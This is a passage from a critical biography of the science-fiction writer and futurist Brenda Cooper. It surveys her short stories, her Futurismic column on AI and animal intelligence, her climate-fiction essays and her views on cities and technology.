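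Reviewers liked *Wilders* less than *Edge of Dark*. Kirkus Reviews called its setting "a half-built world" and objected that characters keep calling the city stifling and unequal while readers see little evidence of either. Publishers Weekly found the technology believable but the story "plodding", mainly because Lou takes so long to tell Coryn the truth. Murray, by contrast, was glad that the facts about the cities came out slowly. Seattle Book Review, in *Wilders (Project Earth)* (2017), liked the plot but thought the writing too simple. Skiffy and Fanty found the book satisfying, though frustrating in places and easy to put down, and praised Cooper for telling a story instead of arguing that wilderness matters.

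### *POST* and the shorter work

*POST*, a stand-alone novel from the small press eSpec Books, came out between the two pairs. The science-fiction podcast Escape Pod dates it to 2016 and Fantastic Fiction to 2017, so it probably appeared in late 2016 or early 2017. It received much less attention than the Pyr novels.

Cooper also published two collections in 2015. *Beyond the Waterfall Door* is an ebook of fantasy stories funded by six authors' joint Kickstarter campaign. *Cracking the Sky*, from Fairwood Press, is all science fiction. Van Pelt's introduction, *Human Futures*, describes stories about robot dogs that compete with real ones on the battlefield, life in an underwater city, and a woman on Earth in love with a distant astronaut. His favourites include "Blood Bonds", which combines speculation about consciousness and AI with a portrait of two sisters. Though he is writing an introduction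 and not a review, his main point is fair that Cooper's stories usually use a technology to put pressure on a family or a couple.

"Callme and Mink", published in *Clarkesworld* in October 2020, is named after two dogs who live with a robot in the form of a woman, in a future that seems to follow some collapse. The robot's job is to train dogs as companions and guards, and to teach people how to look after them (Silverwolf, *Clarkesworld #169, October 2020*, 2020). The story also involves a sick child. The robot can imitate most human feelings but calls this "always a lie" (quoted in MetaFilter, *let them know you are strong and peaceful*, 2020). When she has decided not to lie to someone, she doesn't show emotions she thinks are out of place.

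The robot carer in *Callme and Mink* declines to comfort people with feelings she doesn't have. This rule is unusual in fiction, where the usual worry is that a machine will fake such feelings. She can still be kind in practical ways, such as matching a family with the right dog, and the dogs can supply the affection. According to Author Wars, the story was reprinted in a 2021 anthology of the year's best robot and AI stories.

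*Seattle* magazine printed a much shorter story, Cooper's *The Windless City* (2022), set in February 2042. Chris Tan, a farmer who has lost her house to tornadoes three times, moves to Seattle because it has none. A robot called Candy carries her luggage to a reception centre for newcomers. There she meets Obiabo, an elderly programmer in an electric wheelchair who left Nigeria because of deadly heat and drought. Chris had assumed that AIs wrote all the code by now. Obiabo tells her they don't, though some AIs worked for her at home.

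The centre gives Chris a bedroom with sunflowers, the use of Candy, and a three-month internship at a dog day care that takes up half the fourteenth floor of a tower. When Chris asks about wind up there, her host admits that the building sometimes sways, and she decides she can live with that. The story is as much an argument for a policy as a piece of fiction, and everyone in it is kind. Cooper leaves out the centre's cost and any residents who object to it, which would be the hard parts for a real city. In a column alongside the story, she mentioned working for "a leading construction company", so she had left city government by 2022.

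*When Mothers Dream* (Fairwood Press, August 2025) mixes stories with poems, some of them new. According to its publisher, the book includes the voices of whales, and one story follows a young dreamer who fights to protect the endangered killer whales of the Pacific Northwest. In another story, a future scientist tries to keep the world safe from bioengineered creatures. This is probably "Biology at the End of the World", which first appeared in *Asimov's* in 2015.

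A third story is about two older women whose grandchildren are being raised by AIs. Fairwood Press doesn't give its title. It may be "The Hand on the Cradle", from a 2016 anthology, but this is a guess based only on the title. Unlike the neighbours in "The Robot's Girl", the grandmothers have a claim on the children, and they have to watch machines do what they once did themselves.

Fairwood Press quotes favourable reviews of the collection. In one, from Metamorphosis Reviews, the reviewer disagreed with some of the characters' philosophy and found the message "hard to miss", but still called the collection moving. The reviewer described the endings as neither Hollywood-happy nor depressingly realistic, a description that also fits much of Cooper's fiction since 2015.

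Cooper has also written for Arizona State University's anthologies. Her story "Elephant Angels" appeared in the first *Hieroglyph* volume in 2014. *From Science Fiction to Poetry*, a page about her from the university's Center for Science and Imagination, lists three later anthologies: *The Weight of Light*, *A Year Without a Winter* and *Overview: Stories in the Stratosphere*. The page doesn't identify her contributions, but her story in *The Weight of Light*, which is about societies that run on solar power, is "For the Snake of Power".

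As of March 2026, Fantastic Fiction listed no new novel by Cooper after *The Making War* in 2020. It listed two 2025 anthologies with short stories by her, one of them another Valdemar volume. No book of hers from 2026 has been found.

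## Work as a futurist writer and speaker

Cooper came to futurism through city government. In a 2009 introduction to readers of the webzine Futurismic, she wrote that she had served on a city's long-term strategy team "a little over a decade ago" (the late 1990s) and found that she loved thinking and talking about the future. She didn't name the city, but it was probably Longview, where she seems to have worked until 1999 or 2000.

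Cooper's mentor was Glen Hiemstra, a futurist who ran the speaking business Futurist.com. She told Rambo in about 2010 that their audiences ten years earlier had not believed rich countries would have too few people. She also wrote articles for Hiemstra's website, including a response to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species, and Cooper heard him speak that month.

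According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Cooper's work for Futurist.com ranged from conference keynotes to leading small-group discussions about the future. Suppose a school district hires a futurist before deciding whether to build two new schools. In a keynote, the futurist might show the staff that birth rates are falling and explain how this has affected schools elsewhere. In a workshop, the futurist might ask them to describe the district in 20 years, first with many more children and then with far fewer, and to look for a decision that would work either way, such as a building that could later become a clinic. The district would still have to decide, but it would have considered possibilities its staff might have missed. It would be unwise to treat any of them as a forecast.

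Cooper opened a live web chat for the *Washington Post* by saying that "neither writers or futurists are terribly good predictors", and pointed to the lack of rocket packs, flying cars and large underwater cities. But she thought writers and futurists occasionally got something right, or started a discussion that led to an invention. A reader then asked who would write realistic fiction about global warming and energy. Cooper later wrote some herself.

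Cooper said that futurists often got the timing wrong and that she had missed social networking "completely". Her forecasts in the Rambo interview support this modesty. She expected standard desktop and laptop designs to look very dated within five years, and printed books to be rare within ten. Laptops still have a keyboard and a hinged screen, and print still outsells ebooks. She also expected 3D printing, which builds objects in layers from a digital design, to become the preferred way to make many things. Manufacturers now print hearing aids, implants and some aircraft parts, but they still mould or cut most of what they make. Her best forecast was about population, which changes slowly and has long statistical records.

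### The column "Today's Tomorrows"

Cooper's monthly column for Futurismic, "Today's Tomorrows", began in 2009 and was still running when Rambo interviewed her. She usually started with recent news about a technology, then described what she expected, and finished with how science-fiction writers had treated it. Her subjects included nanotechnology and cloning, which she chose because she was so busy that she wanted a copy of herself. She took up 3D printing after a panel at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal left her dreaming about the printers for days. The research also gave her ideas for fiction, including "The Robot's Girl", which grew out of an article about robots that looked after children in Japan.

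The December 2009 column in Futurismic, on animal intelligence, is a good example of the method. Cooper cited news of Alex, a parrot who could say about a hundred words, Betsy, a border collie who understood more than 300, and Hobbie-J, a rat that scientists had made cleverer by increasing the activity of one gene. She predicted that people would get better at recognising intelligence in animals, breed and train them for it, and eventually engineer it.

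She then imagined scientists, probably working for the military, making dogs or dolphins clever enough to do more work. In her scenario, the animals become clever enough to complain, or a human patron takes offence on their behalf, and campaigners win them legal rights. For fiction, she recommended Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", in which scientists raise a man's intelligence after a trial on a laboratory animal; David Brin's Uplift novels, in which older species raise younger ones to intelligence; and a recent story by Hannu Rajaniemi whose heroes are two animals.

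Two of her three predictions were safe because people were already doing both things. She was too hopeful in thinking that dogs might soon have the vocabulary of a five-year-old, which is thousands of words. The imagined sequence is more useful than the predictions because it describes a problem that would arise whenever the engineering succeeded: an animal clever enough to do skilled work may also be clever enough to object to it.

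### "Machines That Think"

Cooper's first full column for Futurismic, *Machines That Think*, came out around the end of May 2009. She had just been to Future in Review, a technology conference in San Diego, where the pace of change struck her. Citing damage to the oceans and atmosphere, clashes between cultures, and economic shocks that crossed the world in a moment, she concluded that people might not be intelligent enough to solve such problems alone, and might need AI to help them keep track of technology and its consequences.

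Her own experience of AI had been discouraging. About twenty years earlier, she had worked on the Douglas Aircraft project, which tried to preserve older engineers' knowledge in a rule-based program, or expert system. The team used software called Knowledge Engineering Environment and flew to Silicon Valley for training, but never got anything useful out of the data it collected. Her biographies mention the project but not this result.

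The AI she found in 2009 was limited too. A robot Einstein from Hanson Robotics and the research institute Calit2 made the right facial expressions, but it didn't reply, and its software needed two reboots while she tried to talk to it. None of the tools would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, but she thought a new car navigation system came closer because it might speak unprompted and suggest other routes.

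Cooper gave no dates, but she expected AI to arrive "in a thousand small ways", in cars, phones, alarm clocks and lawnmowers, long before it resembled the AI of most fiction or tried "to run the world". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the writer Kevin Kelly and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected thinking machines to bring about a singularity. She thought they might be right in principle but saw no research results to support them. This rather relieved her, since such machines might not take much notice of people.

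Cooper gave no dates, so only the order of the events she predicted can be checked, and for more than a decade it was right. AI spread through phones, cars and household gadgets while long conversations with machines remained fiction. But she didn't foresee that a few general-purpose systems would then take over many of the small jobs. The same chatbot can now plan a journey, explain a contract and write software. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and has found that the length of the longest tasks models can finish about half the time doubles within months. Research results of the kind Cooper found lacking in 2009 now exist, though they don't show that a singularity will follow.

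One of her readers, Stephen, came closer to describing how this happened. He argued in the comments that programmers could build a large, fast neural network, teach it with goals and examples, and get useful results without necessarily understanding why. Companies now build AI in roughly this way. The failure at Douglas was good evidence against writing experts' knowledge down as rules, but it provided little evidence about machines that learn from data.

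Another reader, Wollff, compared an AI to a brain in a jar, which can do only what its output channels allow. Cooper agreed that people were "way too afraid", because they could pull the plug, "in the short term, anyway". She still favoured work on friendly AI, meaning AI that treats people well. She compared this work to giving up oil, which would solve some problems whether or not it solved global warming.

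Cooper's qualification about the short term has held up better than her reassurance, because AI has many more output channels in late 2026. Agents built on chatbots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. People can still shut down such an agent, but it may have sent the email or spent the money before anyone notices.

In the fiction part of the column, she complained that films usually make AI a villain with a hidden weakness, and said that novels often treat it better. She recommended Syne Mitchell's *Technogenesis* and Robert J. Sawyer's *WWW: Wake*, both about the internet becoming conscious. In the comments, she wondered whether people might become more like machines while machines became more like people, which was the subject of *Edge of Dark* six years later.

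### Dogs, wild places and climate fiction

Cooper's later non-fiction is more about what cities and the natural world need from technology than about AI. Open Road Media names two outlets for her non-fiction, *Slate* and the Seattle news site Crosscut. "Smart Cities Go to the Dogs" (2013) was probably her *Slate* article, and she returned to the theme on Crosscut in "Seattle's 'smart city' thinking should include dogs" (2015). A keen cyclist, she argued that planning for dogs might matter as much as planning for bicycles. Seattle had about 153,000 dogs and 107,000 children, and 158,000 households owned bicycles.

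She concluded from these figures that about a quarter of residents owned a dog or a bicycle. That doesn't follow, because she had counted dogs and households rather than people, but her argument didn't depend on it. She wanted planners to include off-leash areas in new park designs, mark good dog-walking routes, and consider a "dog master plan". She also suggested radio chips to reassure restaurant and theatre owners that a working dog was genuine. US disability rules don't let businesses demand such proof, so the chips would have to be voluntary. The essay doesn't mention AI, and most of her proposals relied on planning and simple physical changes more than on computers.

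*Stories of Your Future* (2016), a guest essay Cooper wrote for Fantasy Book Cafe, was published the day before *Spear of Light*. In it, she described herself as an early adopter who also needed to get soil under her fingernails. She thought technology's most important task over the next fifty years might be to protect wild places. Drones would guard elephants from poachers, sensors would detect poisons in the sea and track wolves and tigers, and live maps would show how climate change affected plants and animals. People would also use machines to help rewild the land, as they do in *Wilders*, which came out the following year.

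In 2009 Cooper had hoped that machines would help people think. In this essay they mostly watch and measure, a more modest and believable role. But when a drone finds a poacher, a ranger still has to respond and a government has to pay the ranger, and she said little about either. The essay also contrasts oddly with *Spear of Light*, whose machines set no value on nature, presumably because people control the drones but not the Next.

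Cooper wanted her fiction to start conversations about such choices. She wrote that the future does not simply happen and that "we make it as we talk about it". She developed the idea with Joey Eschrich, an editor at Arizona State University, in *From Guilt To Hope* (2019), an essay for *Locus* about climate fiction. They argued that hopeful stories, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's *New York 2140*, show the decisions and tools that could get people through the crisis, and that despairing ones, such as Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, can shock readers into action, show how climate change worsens existing inequalities, and help people grieve for places they are losing.

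The argument about grief is the most persuasive part, because it doesn't depend on a novel changing anyone's behaviour. Cooper and Eschrich offered no evidence that frightened readers go on to act, and some may give up. They also wrote that people already had "at least most of the technology" needed to limit climate change. In 2009, Cooper had feared that people weren't clever enough to solve such problems without AI, but by 2019 she saw more of the difficulty in politics and public will.

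The essay introduced *A Year Without a Winter*, a book whose fiction the two edited with help from Cynthia Selin. The project took its inspiration from 1816, when a volcanic eruption in what is now Indonesia caused a "year without a summer" and Mary Shelley conceived *Frankenstein*. The editors brought writers together in Arizona with experts on climate science, environmental history and public policy, and took them overnight to Arcosanti, an experimental desert city. Tobias Buckell, Nancy Kress, Nnedi Okorafor and Vandana Singh each wrote a story for the book, and three of the four stories made *Locus*'s recommended reading list.

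### Inclusion, and AI again

In *Seattle's Inclusionary Future* (2022), the *Seattle* magazine column that accompanied "The Windless City", Cooper expected climate refugees to come to the city, mostly from other US states, and argued that trying to keep them out would fail. She said Seattle should ask for the skills it needed, help people move, and find them work, so that charities would not have to support them fully. She thought homelessness might be the city's hardest fairness problem in 2022, but that money and leadership could improve matters a lot by 2042.

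She also wrote about her own employer, a construction company whose senior executives were all white men that year. She was almost certain that its leadership would be far more diverse by 2045. She discussed who gets hired and promoted, but not whether AI might reduce the number of jobs. Her plan for the city to welcome newcomers by finding them work depends on there being enough jobs. She named two local organisations as models for helping homeless people, but didn't say where the city would house all the new arrivals.

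In December 2022, Cooper discussed optimism, climate change and science fiction with the futurist Gerd Leonhard in The Good Future Project's *A conversation with Gerd Leonhard and Brenda Cooper*. It came out a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI familiar to the public.

AI was again a main subject when she appeared on the Synthetic Minds podcast, probably in 2024. Its host, the futurist Mark van Rijmenam, summarised the episode in The Digital Speaker's *Telling Stories to Envision the Future with Brenda Cooper*. He wrote that her construction company was using basic AI and robotics, and that she stressed how quickly such technologies might have an impact over the next two decades. He also wrote that she wanted developers to build ethical frameworks into AI and businesses to use it against climate change.

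If van Rijmenam's summary is accurate, Cooper had become more urgent about AI since 2009, when she gave no dates and thought people were too afraid. But van Rijmenam advises companies for a living, and much of the summary is general advice to executives about experimenting and learning from failure. The remark about her own workplace is specific enough that it probably came from her, though it is harder to tell how much of the rest did.

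Arizona State University has been her most productive affiliation. She was contributing to its Hieroglyph project by 2013, and an XPRIZE profile from after 2018 lists her as an Imaginary College Fellow of its Center for Science and the Imagination. In the university's feature "From Science Fiction to Poetry", probably from about 2025, the center credits her with bridging "data-driven forecasting and storytelling". "Data-driven forecasting" is a grander description than Cooper's own. Her columns relied on news, conferences and reading, and she repeatedly denied being much of a predictor.

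Hieroglyph's *Creative Fire* lists Cooper on the Futurist Board of the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats to human survival. A later XPRIZE profile, from 2025 or after, gives her company as Futuriter, LLC, but lists no role at the foundation. On her home page, Cooper still describes herself as someone who "writes and talks about the future", but she doesn't mention generative AI there. No statement by her on generative AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so van Rijmenam's summary is the latest known account of her views on AI.
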